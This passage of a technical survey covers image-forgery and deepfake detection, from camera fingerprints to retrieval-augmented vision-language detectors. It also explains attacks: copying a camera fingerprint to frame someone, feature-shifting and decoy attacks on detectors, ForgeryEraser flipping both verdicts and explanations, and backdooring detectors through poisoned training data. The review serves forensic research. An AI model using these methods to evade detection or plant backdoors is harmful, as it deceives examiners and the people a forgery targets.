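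$$\hat K=\frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in three photographs and residuals of 3, −1 and 1, the estimate is 300/30,000, or 0.01, so the pixel reads about 1% too high. Using more photographs cancels out more of the random noise without removing the fingerprint.

The examiner then computes the correlation between the suspect picture's residual $W$ and $I\hat K$, the fingerprint multiplied by the picture. The multiplication is needed because the fingerprint's effect grows with brightness. A pixel that reads 1% too high adds two brightness levels at a brightness of 200 but only half a level at 50. Repeating the calculation in a small window that moves across the picture can locate a forgery, since pixels from another camera should not match the fingerprint.

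Authentic areas can also have a low correlation. Dark areas contain little of the fingerprint, fully white areas contain none, and the denoising filter leaves some fine texture in the residual. A low value is therefore suspicious only where the brightness and texture would normally give a high one. The examiner also needs the camera or a set of its photographs, and has to undo any cropping, rotation or resizing so that the pixels line up.

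### Patch-consistency networks

Neural networks can compare patches of a single picture without needing other photographs from the same camera. Rozsa, Zhong and Boult (2020) describe and then attack three such detectors in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization*.

One is EXIF-SC, the detector that Huh and colleagues applied to the spliced car. EXIF metadata are the camera settings and other details that a camera stores in the image file. For each pair of patches, a network predicts whether they share a value for each of 83 EXIF attributes, and a smaller network combines the predictions into one consistency score. Comparing one patch with all the others gives a consistency map. EXIF-SC makes many of these maps and uses mean shift, a clustering method, to find the pattern that most of them share.

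SpliceRadar turns each 72×72-pixel patch into 100 numbers. Its network learned to identify camera models, with a penalty for keeping information about the picture's subject. Noiseprint produces a noise pattern the size of the whole image. Its training made the patterns similar for two patches from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and different for any other pair.

Owen Mayer and Matthew Stamm's forensic similarity network is more general. It first learns features by identifying camera models, then learns to determine whether two patches have the same forensic traces. Because it only compares patches, it can work on images from camera models absent from its training data.

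SpliceRadar and Noiseprint sort the patches of a picture into two groups by fitting a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to their features. As Rozsa and colleagues point out, these detectors always mark part of the picture as manipulated. In an authentic photograph, the two groups might be sky and foliage. The resulting map can show where a forgery would be, but a separate test is needed to establish whether the picture was forged.

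### TruFor and its confidence map

TruFor addresses this problem with a separate score for the whole image. Guillaro and colleagues based the score on an improved fingerprint, Noiseprint++, which also captures how a picture was processed after it left the camera. They trained the fingerprint on 24,757 authentic photographs from 1,475 camera models, processed with 512 combinations of resizing, compression and lighting changes. Two patches count as a match only if they share the camera model, the position and the editing history.

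The training loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{\sum_{j\in N_i}e^{-s(i,j)}}{\sum_{j\in B\setminus\{i\}}e^{-s(i,j)}}$$

where $B$ is a batch of patches, $N_i$ is the set of patches that match patch $i$, and $s(i,j)$ is the squared distance between two fingerprints. Suppose a patch has one match at a squared distance of 0.5 and two other patches at 2 and 3. The fraction is 0.77 and the loss is 0.27. Moving the match to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.19.

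Noiseprint++ needs no forgeries for training, but the rest of TruFor does. A second network receives the fingerprint and the colour image and learns from forgeries with known masks to produce an anomaly map. TruFor therefore doesn't compare patches with an explicit reference, and its accuracy depends on the forgeries it was trained on. In tests by Dou and colleagues, a version trained on older datasets had an F1 of 0.61 on splices but 0.22 on AI edits.

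TruFor's confidence map comes from a third network, which learns to predict how far the anomaly map is right at each pixel. Its training target is

$$t_i=g_i a_i+(1-g_i)(1-a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the anomaly value and $g_i$ is 1 for a forged pixel and 0 for an untouched one. An anomaly value of 0.9 gives a target of 0.9 if the pixel is forged but 0.1 if it is untouched.

TruFor calculates a score for the whole image from the anomaly map's average, mean square, maximum and minimum, each weighted by the predicted confidence. For example, if an image has four equal areas with anomaly values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.3. If the confidence is 0.1 in the first area and 0.9 in the others, the weighted average is 0.13, so a single doubtful anomaly is less likely to cause a false alarm. Guillaro and colleagues advise ignoring the anomaly map when the whole-image score indicates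 an authentic image.

The confidence network learned from the same forgeries as the anomaly network, so it may also be wrong about an unfamiliar type of edit.

### Building a prototype from the test image

Newer detectors average features from the suspect picture itself to form a prototype. ADCD-Net, which Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ADCD-Net*, designed for scanned and photographed documents, assumes that forgers change the text and leave most of the background alone. A text-recognition model produces a map $b$ that is 1 for background and 0 for text. If $f_i$ is the feature vector at position $i$, the prototype and the similarity map are

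$$p=\frac{\sum_i b_i f_i}{\sum_i b_i},\qquad S_i=\frac{f_i\cdot p}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A position with a low cosine similarity $S_i$ differs from the average background. ADCD-Net calculates maps of this similarity at several scales and uses them to adjust the features from which it predicts the final mask, so the mask depends only partly on this comparison.

Black letters differ from white paper even in an unaltered document, and this difference could hide the much weaker traces of forgery. ADCD-Net therefore learns to separate content features from forgery features. During training, it scrambles the positions of the forgery features, and a network then has to reconstruct the document. This pushes information about the content into the content features.

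Wong and colleagues report that ADCD-Net outperformed the best existing methods by an average of 20.79% across five types of distortion. This gain is for the whole model, including a component that reduces its reliance on JPEG traces when cropping or resizing has shifted the grid, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the prototype alone.

A prototype is an average over an area, so any forged patches in that area distort it. Suppose every untouched patch has the features (1, 0) and every forged patch has (0, 1). The table shows the effect of including more forged patches in the reference.

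| Forged share of the reference | Similarity of untouched patches | Similarity of forged patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A few manipulated patches in the reference do little harm, but at 50% the map no longer separates manipulated patches from untouched ones, and above that it marks the untouched ones. In documents, the most likely problem is a deletion. If a forger covers a line of a contract with blank paper, the text-recognition model will classify the forged area as background and include it in the reference. One deleted line would hardly change the average, but several large deletions might.

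### Refining a detector's first map

ForenScope, Dou and colleagues' localizer, has an optional step that uses its own first map to choose the references, because photographs have no equivalent of a document's background. Let $q_i$ be the probability of forgery that ForenScope first assigns to position $i$ on a 37×37 grid. Positions with $q_i$ above 0.7 contribute to a prototype for forged areas, with weight $q_i - 0.7$. Positions with $q_i$ below 0.3 contribute to a prototype for untouched areas, with weight $0.3 - q_i$. ForenScope ignores the positions in between. Each prototype is the weighted average of the features at its positions. ForenScope then subtracts each position's cosine similarity to the untouched prototype from its similarity to the forged one, multiplies the difference by 8, and adds the result to the position's original score before converting the sum to a probability.

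Suppose a position has a score of −1, which corresponds to a forgery probability of 0.27. Its similarity is 0.65 to the forged prototype and 0.45 to the untouched one. The difference of 0.2, multiplied by 8, adds 1.6 to the score. The new score is 0.6 and the probability is 0.65, which is high enough to add the position to the mask.

This step raised F1 on all nine outside datasets, by 0.001 to 0.030, with an average gain of 0.014. On held-out images from GIFTBench, the collection used for training, F1 fell from 0.891 to 0.885 for single edits but rose from 0.871 to 0.896 for edits whose boundaries a diffusion model had smoothed over. Dou and colleagues calculated F1 only on manipulated images, so these figures don't show whether the step adds false marks to authentic photographs.

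Because the weights come from the first map, errors in that map also distort the reference. If the map gives a forged area a probability of 0.1, that area counts as untouched and gets the same weight as a truly untouched area with the same probability. This can happen in practice because localizers tend to miss unfamiliar forgeries. If the map gives an untouched area a high probability of forgery, that area defines the forged prototype, and the error can spread to similar patches.

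When no position exceeds 0.7, ForenScope uses all positions for the forged prototype and weights them by $q_i$. If the first map is low everywhere, both prototypes are close to the average of the whole picture, so the correction is small. Refinement can extend or trim a partial detection but does little for a forgery that the first map missed completely. When Dou and colleagues trained ForenScope only on an older dataset, refinement raised its F1 on Br-Gen, one of the outside datasets, from 0.191 to just 0.210.

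### SAFIRE's partition by source

SAFIRE, a 2025 detector, adapts Segment Anything, a general model that outlines the object at a point the user chooses. SAFIRE instead outlines the area that came from the same source as the chosen point. It repeats this for points across the picture and groups the results, which can divide the picture into more than two sources without first identifying which area is untouched.

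Dividing a picture into its sources suits a composite of several photographs, where a single "normal" reference may not exist. But the division doesn't show which source is the original. If two photographs each supply half of a composite, the choice of which half to call the forgery is arbitrary.

A pretrained version of SAFIRE did poorly in the tests by Dou and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.33 on splices and 0.19 on AI edits. It scored 0.29 on images that combined two to four separate manipulations, compared with 0.48 for TruFor. The scoring used a single mask of forged pixels, so SAFIRE got no credit for separating one manipulation from another. Dou and colleagues also warn that such results compare the designs poorly because the models were trained differently.

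### Comparison with a set of authentic photographs

A fully generated picture has no untouched area, so the reference has to come from other pictures. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect picture with about 3,000 authentic photographs. Its method, MDMF, divides a picture into 49 squares of 32×32 pixels. DINOv2, the encoder that PUDD also uses, turns each square into an embedding, and a small trained network reduces each embedding to one number. The list of 49 numbers, $Z(x)$, is the picture's signature.

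The similarity between two pictures is

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Z(x)-Z(y)\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With reference photographs $x_1,\dots,x_R$, the score of a suspect picture $y$ is

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{R^2}\sum_{r,r'}k(x_r,x_{r'})+1-\frac{2}{R}\sum_r k(x_r,y)$$

This is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. The first term is the average similarity among the references, and the 1 is the suspect picture's similarity to itself. If the references have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, a picture with an average similarity of 0.8 to them scores 0.8 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.2, while one with an average similarity of 0.4 scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.0. MDMF flags pictures that score above a threshold.

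For a given set of references, the first two terms are the same for every suspect picture, so the ranking depends only on a picture's average similarity to the references. This explains why the size of the reference set hardly matters. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 photographs changed the AUC from 95.61% to 95.65% in one training run, and by at most about 0.1 percentage points in any of five runs.

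Zhang and colleagues also prove that the statistic separates real from generated pictures when the samples are large enough. But the error in their bound depends on $\sqrt{1/M+1/N}$, where $M$ is the number of references and $N$ is the number of test pictures. When an examiner has only one suspect picture, $N=1$, and adding references cannot make that term small. The evidence for single pictures is therefore mainly experimental.

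In the best of five training runs, MDMF had an average AUC of 95.7% on ImageNet photographs and the output of nine generators, compared with 93.8% for the next-best method, F-ConV. The other four runs scored between 94.6% and 95.2%, still better than F-ConV. Training used pictures from only one older generator, ProGAN, so the method generalised well to the nine in the test. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was less successful on a collection of newer generators, with an average AUC of 77.8%, including 80.1% on FLUX, 68.1% on Midjourney and 62.9% on Playground.

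The distribution test outperformed an ordinary classifier only when it used the patch signatures, scoring 95.7% against the classifier's 93.2%. With one embedding for the whole picture, the distribution test scored 86.5% and the classifier 90.1%. This is probably because an embedding of the whole picture mostly describes its subject, so a distribution test on it partly measures whether the subject is unusual.

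Because the method measures distance from the references, it can misclassify an unusual photograph as generated. Zhang and colleagues found that the authentic images with high scores included a heavily compressed photograph of a macaw, a blurry brown bear, a black-and-white school bus and an impressionist painting of a cat. The contents of the reference set may therefore matter much more than its size. In the main test, the references and the authentic test images both came from ImageNet, which favours the method. An examiner checking an old newspaper photograph would need references of the same kind.

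MDMF can highlight the squares that contributed most to a high score, but it can't show a matching photograph beside them because the score is an average over thousands. Zhang and colleagues tested it on compressed, blurred and noisy pictures but not against an adaptive attacker. At the strongest blur, its AUC fell to 81.2%, compared with 72.7% for F-ConV.

### Copying a camera's fingerprint

An attacker can forge a reference match without access to the detector or the camera. If Alice has posted photographs online, a forger can estimate her camera's fingerprint from them, just as an examiner would, and add it to another picture $J$:

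$$J'=J(1+\alpha\hat K)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The result will correlate with Alice's camera, so the forger can make her appear to have taken it. The same trick could give a pasted object the fingerprint of the picture around it.

Goljan, Fridrich and Mo Chen proposed the triangle test as a defence. It relies on the forger's estimate of the fingerprint also containing a little of the random noise from each photograph used to make it. This noise ends up in the forged picture.

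The examiner makes a clean estimate of the fingerprint from photographs that the forger never had. For each of Alice's public photographs, the examiner then computes three correlations: between the photograph and the fingerprint, between the suspect picture and the fingerprint, and between the photograph and the suspect picture. If the photograph and the suspect picture share only the fingerprint, the third correlation should be roughly the product of the first two. For example, if the first two are 0.2 and 0.1, the third should be about 0.02. A measured value of 0.05 would suggest that the forger used that photograph.

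The test works only if the examiner has some of the photographs the forger used. It becomes harder as the forger uses more photographs, because each one then leaves less of its own noise in the estimate.

### Shifting patch features

The networks that compare patches require a different attack. PGD needs the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, but EXIF-SC, SpliceRadar and Noiseprint end with a clustering step that provides no usable gradient. Rozsa and colleagues therefore attacked the features that go into this step. If every patch has nearly the same features, no clustering method can separate the forged ones.

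The attack averages the features of all fully authentic patches to get a target $t$. For each patch $P_i$, whether authentic or forged, it calculates the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\lVert t-f(P_i)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's feature extractor. It combines the gradients into one array $G$ the size of the image and updates the image by

$$X_{n+1}=X_n-\alpha\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_\infty}$$

With $\alpha=5$, no pixel value changes by more than 5 levels in one step. The attack takes up to 50 steps and keeps the version whose patches are closest to the target on average. It requires a mask of the forgery, which a forger would have, and white-box access to the feature extractor.

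The table gives F1 scores on two standard sets of spliced images, Columbia and DSO-1, before and after the attack, using the best threshold for each map.

| Detector | Columbia, before | Columbia, after | DSO-1, before | DSO-1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| SpliceRadar | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Noiseprint | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The remaining scores overstate the detectors' performance, because a detector that declared every pixel authentic would get 0.57 on Columbia and 0.28 on DSO-1. The attack therefore left SpliceRadar almost useless on Columbia. The perturbations were fairly large, though Rozsa and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. The biggest change in a Columbia image averaged between 12 and 22 levels out of 255, depending on the detector.

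Attacks transferred unevenly between detectors. Columbia images made to fool EXIF-SC lowered SpliceRadar's F1 to 0.58, as much as a direct attack did, but images made to fool SpliceRadar left EXIF-SC's F1 at 0.90. The perturbations against EXIF-SC were stronger, but rescaling both sets showed that strength alone didn't explain the difference.

Noiseprint resisted the attack best. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that this is because its output is as large as the image, whereas the other two methods compress each patch into a short list of numbers, so different patches can more easily end up with the same features. Later work showed that some of this resistance was due to the choice of target.

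### Planting a decoy

*Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics* (Boato, De Natale and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack so that the detector misses the forged area and also marks an authentic one as forged. In one example, the forger had added a person on the left of a group photograph. After the attack, the detector's map marked someone else in the picture.

Their attack moves patches inside the decoy area towards a "forged" target and all other patches, including the truly forged ones, towards a "pristine" target. For EXIF-SC, the pristine target is ten times the average of the authentic patches, and the forged target is its exact opposite. For Noiseprint, the pristine target is zero everywhere, and the forged target is five times the average of the forged patches. Exaggerating the targets drives the two groups far apart so that the clustering step will separate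 them.

The attacker has to know the feature extractor but not the clustering method or the threshold, so the attack requires less than full white-box access. The table shows how well each detector's map separated the true forgery and the decoy from the rest of the picture, measured by pixel-level AUC. The decoys covered about 2% of each picture.

| Detector | Images | True forgery, before | True forgery, after | Decoy, before | Decoy, after |
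|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | DSO-1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| EXIF-SC | Columbia | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Noiseprint | DSO-1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Noiseprint | Columbia | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The true forgery remained slightly visible, but an examiner could not easily use this to locate it. At the best threshold for finding it, the map covered at least 85% of the forged pixels but also more than half of the untouched background. At most other thresholds, the forgery disappeared and much of the decoy remained.

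The new targets also hid forgeries better than a single average did. Noiseprint's AUC for the true forgery was 0.68 on DSO-1 and 0.55 on Columbia under the new attack, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 under Boato and colleagues' own implementation of the 2020 attack.

A second detector offered some protection if the attacker had not prepared for it. After an attack on Noiseprint, EXIF-SC still found the true forgeries almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.82 on DSO-1 and 0.93 on Columbia. After an attack on EXIF-SC, Noiseprint's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.82 on DSO-1 and from 0.85 to 0.70 on Columbia. In both cases, the detector that was not attacked performed close to chance at finding the decoys.

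Attacking both detectors in turn removed most of this protection. Both detectors marked the decoy, with AUCs from 0.92 to 1.00, whichever attack came first. Hiding the true forgery from both was harder. The attack on EXIF-SC, when it came second, partly undid the attack on Noiseprint, whose AUC for the true forgery on DSO-1 rose back to 0.77. A stronger attack on Noiseprint reduced this effect.

The same idea could work against detectors that build prototypes from the test image. ADCD-Net averages background features to form its reference, and an attacker with access to the model's weights could move the features of forged text towards that average. The attacker could also change the reference by perturbing the background.

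Neither Rozsa and colleagues nor Boato and colleagues report whether their perturbations survive the compression and resizing that social networks apply. This processing might weaken the attack, but it also weakens the traces that the detectors need.

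## Retrieving labelled examples for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, so it can explain its verdict in plain words. In mid-2025, general-purpose models were still weak at detecting forgeries. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on face swaps, altered expressions and fully generated images, without training them for the task. The models wrote coherent explanations and noticed surface flaws, but they were not dependable enough to use alone.

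Retrieval-augmented detection gives a vision-language model labelled examples to compare with the suspect image. An encoder first turns a collection of real and fake images into embeddings, and the system stores these with their labels in a database. The system then embeds the suspect image, finds the $k$ most similar examples in the database, usually by cosine similarity, and passes them to the model along with the image. DkNN also searches for neighbours, but it only counts their labels, whereas a vision-language model can in principle judge whether each example is relevant. Developers can add examples from a new image generator to the database without retraining the model.

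### One query in four systems

Suppose the suspect image is a portrait, and the five most similar cases in the database are three fakes and two authentic photographs. Four recent systems would use these cases differently.

*SPARK-IL* (Bougueffa Eutamene, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority vote without using a language model, so it would classify the portrait as fake by three votes to two and give no reasons. *RAVID* (Keita, Bougueffa Eutamene and colleagues, 2025) shows a vision-language model the five pictures with their labels, then the portrait, and the model answers only "real" or "fake".

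*RAIDX* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives its model the portrait and a sentence stating that two of the five most similar images are real and three are fake. The model does not receive those images. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *VRAG-DFD* retrieves a written description of each similar face, such as "fake: the lips are blurry and lack fine lines", and its model checks the descriptions against the portrait.

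A single retrieved example can change a language model's verdict when the decision is close. Language models don't follow a fixed rule, but suppose for illustration that one would give the portrait a 40% chance of being fake without any references, and that each retrieved fake doubles the odds while each authentic photograph halves them. The odds start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Three fakes and two authentic photographs raise them to 1.33, a probability of 57%, so the verdict is "fake". If one of the three fakes had been an authentic photograph instead, the odds would have fallen to 0.33 and the probability to 25%.

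### How much retrieval adds

The table compares each system's results with and without retrieval, in percent. The figures for VRAG-DFD are average AUCs over five face datasets, and the others are accuracies.

| System | What the final step receives | Training of the final step | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVID | 13 labelled images | None | 49.9 (random images instead) | 93.9 |
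| RAIDX | Number of real and fake neighbours | Reinforcement learning | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| SPARK-IL | Labels of up to 20 neighbours | None, since it is a vote | 90.3 | 94.6 |
| VRAG-DFD | Five written descriptions | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 79.4 | 92.0 |

Only RAVID and SPARK-IL share a benchmark, which contains images from 19 sources, so the results in the other rows aren't comparable. The gains also measure different things, because each paper removed retrieval differently.

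RAVID's gain of 44 points is the largest and the most misleading, because its vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, seems mostly to repeat the labels it receives. OpenFlamingo had no training in forgery detection, and with randomly chosen reference images it did no better than guessing. With one retrieved image, it scored exactly 50% on 18 of the 19 sources. On the remaining source it scored 50.08%, which matches the share of real images in that set, so it apparently classified every image as real. It needed three retrieved images to reach 93.5%.

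RAVID's accuracy depends mostly on its encoder. Keita and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captions that began with "Camera" for real images and "Deepfake" for generated ones. Using three retrieved images, RAVID was 93.5% accurate with this encoder and 79.8% accurate with the original CLIP. The training method comes from an earlier detector, C2P-CLIP, which classifies the embedding directly and scored 93.8% on the same benchmark without retrieving anything.

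Retrieval may help more on unfamiliar material. Keita and colleagues report an average accuracy of 78.8% for RAVID and 55.1% for C2P-CLIP on twelve further datasets, two of real photographs and ten of generated or altered images. RAVID's database contained only real photographs and images from ProGAN, an older generator, in four categories (horses, chairs, cats and cars), so it had no examples from the newer generators in this test.

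The paper also reports that RAVID withstands blur and JPEG compression much better than C2P-CLIP, with an average accuracy of 80.3% against 63.4%. This comparison is less convincing because at least some of C2P-CLIP's figures are probably wrong. Nearly all of the difference comes from eight of the 19 sources, while the two detectors were within about two points of each other on the other 11. On some of the eight, C2P-CLIP's reported accuracy is as low as 1.2%, far below chance, and six of its figures are identical at two strengths of blur.

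SPARK-IL searches by frequency content. A Fourier transform separates gradual changes in a signal from rapid ones, and generated images often have unusual patterns in some frequency ranges. SPARK-IL applies the transform to both the pixels and the CLIP features, processes four frequency bands separately, and combines the results into one embedding. Its gain of 4.3 points from retrieval is easier to interpret than RAVID's, because the version without retrieval uses the same features and a trained classifier.

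However, the reported average of 94.6% is slightly too high. The mean of the 19 results is 94.2%, less than half a percentage point above RAVID.

Bougueffa Eutamene and colleagues also designed SPARK-IL to learn new generators by adding their images to the database and updating the encoder in small steps. As evidence that this works, they cite the rise in accuracy when the detector used more neighbours. But the generators in the database stayed the same in that experiment, so it doesn't test whether SPARK-IL can learn a new generator without forgetting the old ones.

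### Training RAIDX to give reasons

RAIDX learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for each training image. An answer earns one point for the correct verdict and another for putting the reasoning and verdict in the required format. Training favours answers that scored above the group's average. If four answers earn 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the better two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

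This method doesn't require human-written explanations, but it doesn't reward accurate reasons. An answer that correctly calls an image fake but cites a nonexistent shadow earns as many points as one that identifies a real flaw. RAIDX also produces a heatmap by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Like other attention maps, it doesn't show whether a marked area raised the probability of "fake". In some of the paper's examples, the verdict is right but the heatmap misses the informative areas.

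Retrieval raised accuracy from 87.5% to 93.1% on SID-Set, a collection of real and generated images, but only from 89.6% to 91.1% on average across six other datasets. To check that the gain came from the neighbours, Li and colleagues replaced the retrieved counts with a fixed reference sentence. Accuracy stayed at 89.6%, so the information in the counts did help a little. The paper also reports accuracy of about 99% for the full system on SID-Set, but does not explain why the retrieval experiment gave a lower figure.

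### How VRAG-DFD weighs conflicting evidence

VRAG-DFD trains its model to assess the retrieved cases critically. Its database contains descriptions of roughly 18,000 video frames from FaceForensics++, about half real. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the descriptions by comparing each fake frame with its original, using a guide to the flaws that each face-manipulation method tends to leave.

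The model first learns to label about 80,000 frames as real or fake. It then studies 9,000 worked examples, in which it examines the face, lists the retrieved evidence for and against its first impression, and reaches a decision. The examples cover three situations:

- The first impression is right and the retrieved evidence is mixed, so the model should keep its view and reject the misleading cases.
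- The first impression is wrong but the evidence is sound, so the model should change its mind.
- Both are wrong, so the model should reject the evidence and look at the face again.

Gemini also wrote these examples, with access to the correct label each time, so the model learned from arguments constructed to reach a known answer. In the third situation in particular, the model has no evidence at that point favouring the right verdict, so the example may teach it to write a convincing justification rather than to work out the verdict.

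The last stage uses GRPO with a reward that depends on whether the first impression conflicts with the retrieved evidence:

| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First impression and evidence agree | +1 | −1 |
| First impression and evidence conflict | +2 | −2 |

Suppose the portrait in the earlier example is authentic and the model's first impression is "real". Three of the five retrieved cases are fake, so the majority conflicts with that impression. The model gains 2 points if it keeps the verdict "real" and loses 2 if it follows the majority. The difference between a right and a wrong verdict is 4 points, compared with 2 when there is no conflict, so the hard cases count for more in training. As with RAIDX, the reward doesn't depend on whether the stated reasons are true.

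In one of the paper's examples, the face is fake but the most similar case in the database is real, with a similarity of 0.670. That case's description mentions consistent lighting. Two fake cases, each with a similarity of 0.650, have descriptions of abnormally smooth skin and blurred lips. The model correctly classifies the face as fake. According to its explanation, the lighting is consistent but doesn't account for the missing skin texture, and the real case matched on content, since both pictures show a woman with glasses.

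To measure this ability, the paper selects test images for which the first impression was right but most of the retrieved cases had the wrong label. VRAG-DFD gave the right final verdict on 96.9% of them. Bad references therefore seldom changed a correct first impression, but a model that ignored its references completely would have scored 100%. A fuller test would also include images for which the first impression was wrong and the references were right.

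VRAG-DFD's average AUC falls by more than 12 points without its references, but most of this benefit doesn't depend on the training in weighing evidence. After the first stage, when the model had only learned to label frames, retrieval already raised the average from 81.3% to 89.6%. The later stages slightly lowered the average without retrieval, from 81.3% to 79.4%, so the model had come to depend on references.

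The retriever may explain much of the gain here too. VRAG-DFD searches with the embeddings of Effort, a deepfake detector that uses CLIP. By itself, Effort has an average AUC of 90.6% on the same five datasets, only 1.4 points below the full system. Since Effort's embeddings tend to place fakes near other fakes, the retrieved labels reflect much of what Effort has already detected. The details in the descriptions matter less. Replacing the descriptions with coarser ones from another dataset lowered the full system's average by only about two points, to 89.8%.

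On one dataset, DFDC, VRAG-DFD scored 81.8%, below Effort's 84.3%. The paper attributes this to the retrieval database, which contains only FaceForensics++ frames and so has few cases relevant to DFDC. Retrieval still improved VRAG-DFD's score, which was about 72% without it.

All four systems search with one embedding of the whole image or face rather than of a particular region, even when the returned description concerns only the mouth. A small edit may barely change such an embedding, so the nearest cases could share the picture's subject instead of its forgery. Li and colleagues left out the partly altered images in SID-Set and acknowledge that RAIDX can't yet handle tampering, although some of their other test sets contain face swaps and inpainted pictures. Bougueffa Eutamene and colleagues note that their frequency analysis is less effective for local traces and suggest retrieving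 patches in future work.

### ForgeryEraser

A written explanation is useful only if it is hard to produce one for the wrong verdict. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, show that an attacker can change the verdict and the explanation together. Their attack, ForgeryEraser, exploits the fact that many detectors use CLIP or a closely related model as their backbone, the pretrained network that supplies their features.

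In ForgeryEraser, the attacker has full access to the public CLIP model but no access to the detectors, and doesn't query them. The attacker also knows whether the picture is fully generated or locally edited, as a forger normally would. CLIP places images and text in the same embedding space, so descriptions of authentic photographs can serve as targets. ForgeryEraser makes small changes to the pixels that move the fake's embedding towards these targets and away from descriptions of forgeries. A detector that uses CLIP's features is then likely to mistake the fake for an authentic photograph.

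The table shows the percentage of fakes that six detectors recognised before and after the attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

| Detector | Type of fake | Before | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA | Fully generated | 99.5 | 47.0 | 26.5 |
| SIDA | Locally edited | 93.7 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| AIDE | Fully generated | 96.5 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
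| FakeVLM | Mostly generated | 99.3 | 55.6 | 37.6 |
| LEGION | Fully generated | 74.7 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Effort | Face forgeries | 90.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Forensics Adapter | Face forgeries | 62.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The direction of the change matters more than its size. When Li and colleagues pushed the embedding away from its original position without a target, Effort still recognised 91.4% of the fakes. When they applied ForgeryEraser to authentic images, the share that Effort accepted as real rose from 67.2% to 95.5%. The attack thus moves both real and fake images towards what these detectors treat as authentic.

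SIDA and FakeVLM also write explanations, and these changed along with the verdict. For a generated picture of a clock, SIDA's explanation originally cited "physically incorrect reflections". After the attack, SIDA classified the picture as real, and its explanation cited "physically accurate light interactions". For a fake face, FakeVLM's explanation changed from "lifeless eyes" to "natural moisture gradients". Li and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how often such false justifications occur. The examples still show that a verdict and explanation that agree are only weak evidence that either is correct, because both can come from the same corrupted features.

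Li and colleagues also compressed the attacked images to JPEG quality 50 and found that the attack remained about as effective against the four detectors they tested. It withstood blurring in most cases. They left AIDE and FakeVLM out of these tests because those detectors often gave every degraded image the same label, even without an attack.

They did not test a detector that uses retrieval, but their results suggest a problem for such systems. RAVID, SPARK-IL and VRAG-DFD all search with encoders based on CLIP, and VRAG-DFD's retriever is Effort itself. If the attack moves a fake's embedding close to those of authentic images, the search will probably return mostly authentic cases, which would support the wrong verdict. RAVID and SPARK-IL seem especially vulnerable because their verdicts depend almost entirely on the retrieved labels. VRAG-DFD makes its initial assessment with a different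 vision encoder, so it might detect a conflict with the retrieved cases, but this would need to be tested.

### Poisoned references and training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a detector relies on. Most of the evidence concerns training data. Developers often train deepfake detectors on datasets from other organisations, and a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor like those in PIP-Net by adding a faint trigger to some of the images. The supplier could then sell the trigger to people who want their fakes to go undetected.

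Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) tested this on eight detectors in *Where the Devil Hides*. They put a trigger made with a secret passcode on about 5% of the training images. They put triggers made with other passcodes on roughly another quarter of the images and kept the correct labels, which taught the detectors to respond only to the secret one. In one version, they put the secret trigger on real faces and labelled them fake, so that detectors would later classify real faces with the trigger as fake. This worked on 98.8% to 100% of the test images, depending on the detector. In the other version, they put the secret trigger on real faces and left the labels correct, so that detectors would later classify fakes with the trigger as real. This worked on 90.1% to 97.7% of the test images. The second version is harder to discover because someone checking the dataset would find no wrong labels.

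Ordinary tests would not have revealed either backdoor, since accuracy on unaltered images never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. Trying random triggers would probably not help either, because triggers made with the wrong passcode seldom work. Yuan and colleagues applied four standard defences, including retraining on clean images and removing most neurons in one layer. With correctly labelled training images, the backdoor still worked at least 84% of the time. It survived compression, but heavy blurring nearly eliminated its effect.

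Some detectors make fakes during training by blending real faces, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. If a real face carries a trigger, the fake made from it carries nearly the same one, so the trigger appears under both the real and fake labels. *Poisoned Forgery Face* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with a trigger that changes noticeably when blending shifts the face. A detector can therefore still be backdoored when its fakes are made from photographs that look trustworthy.

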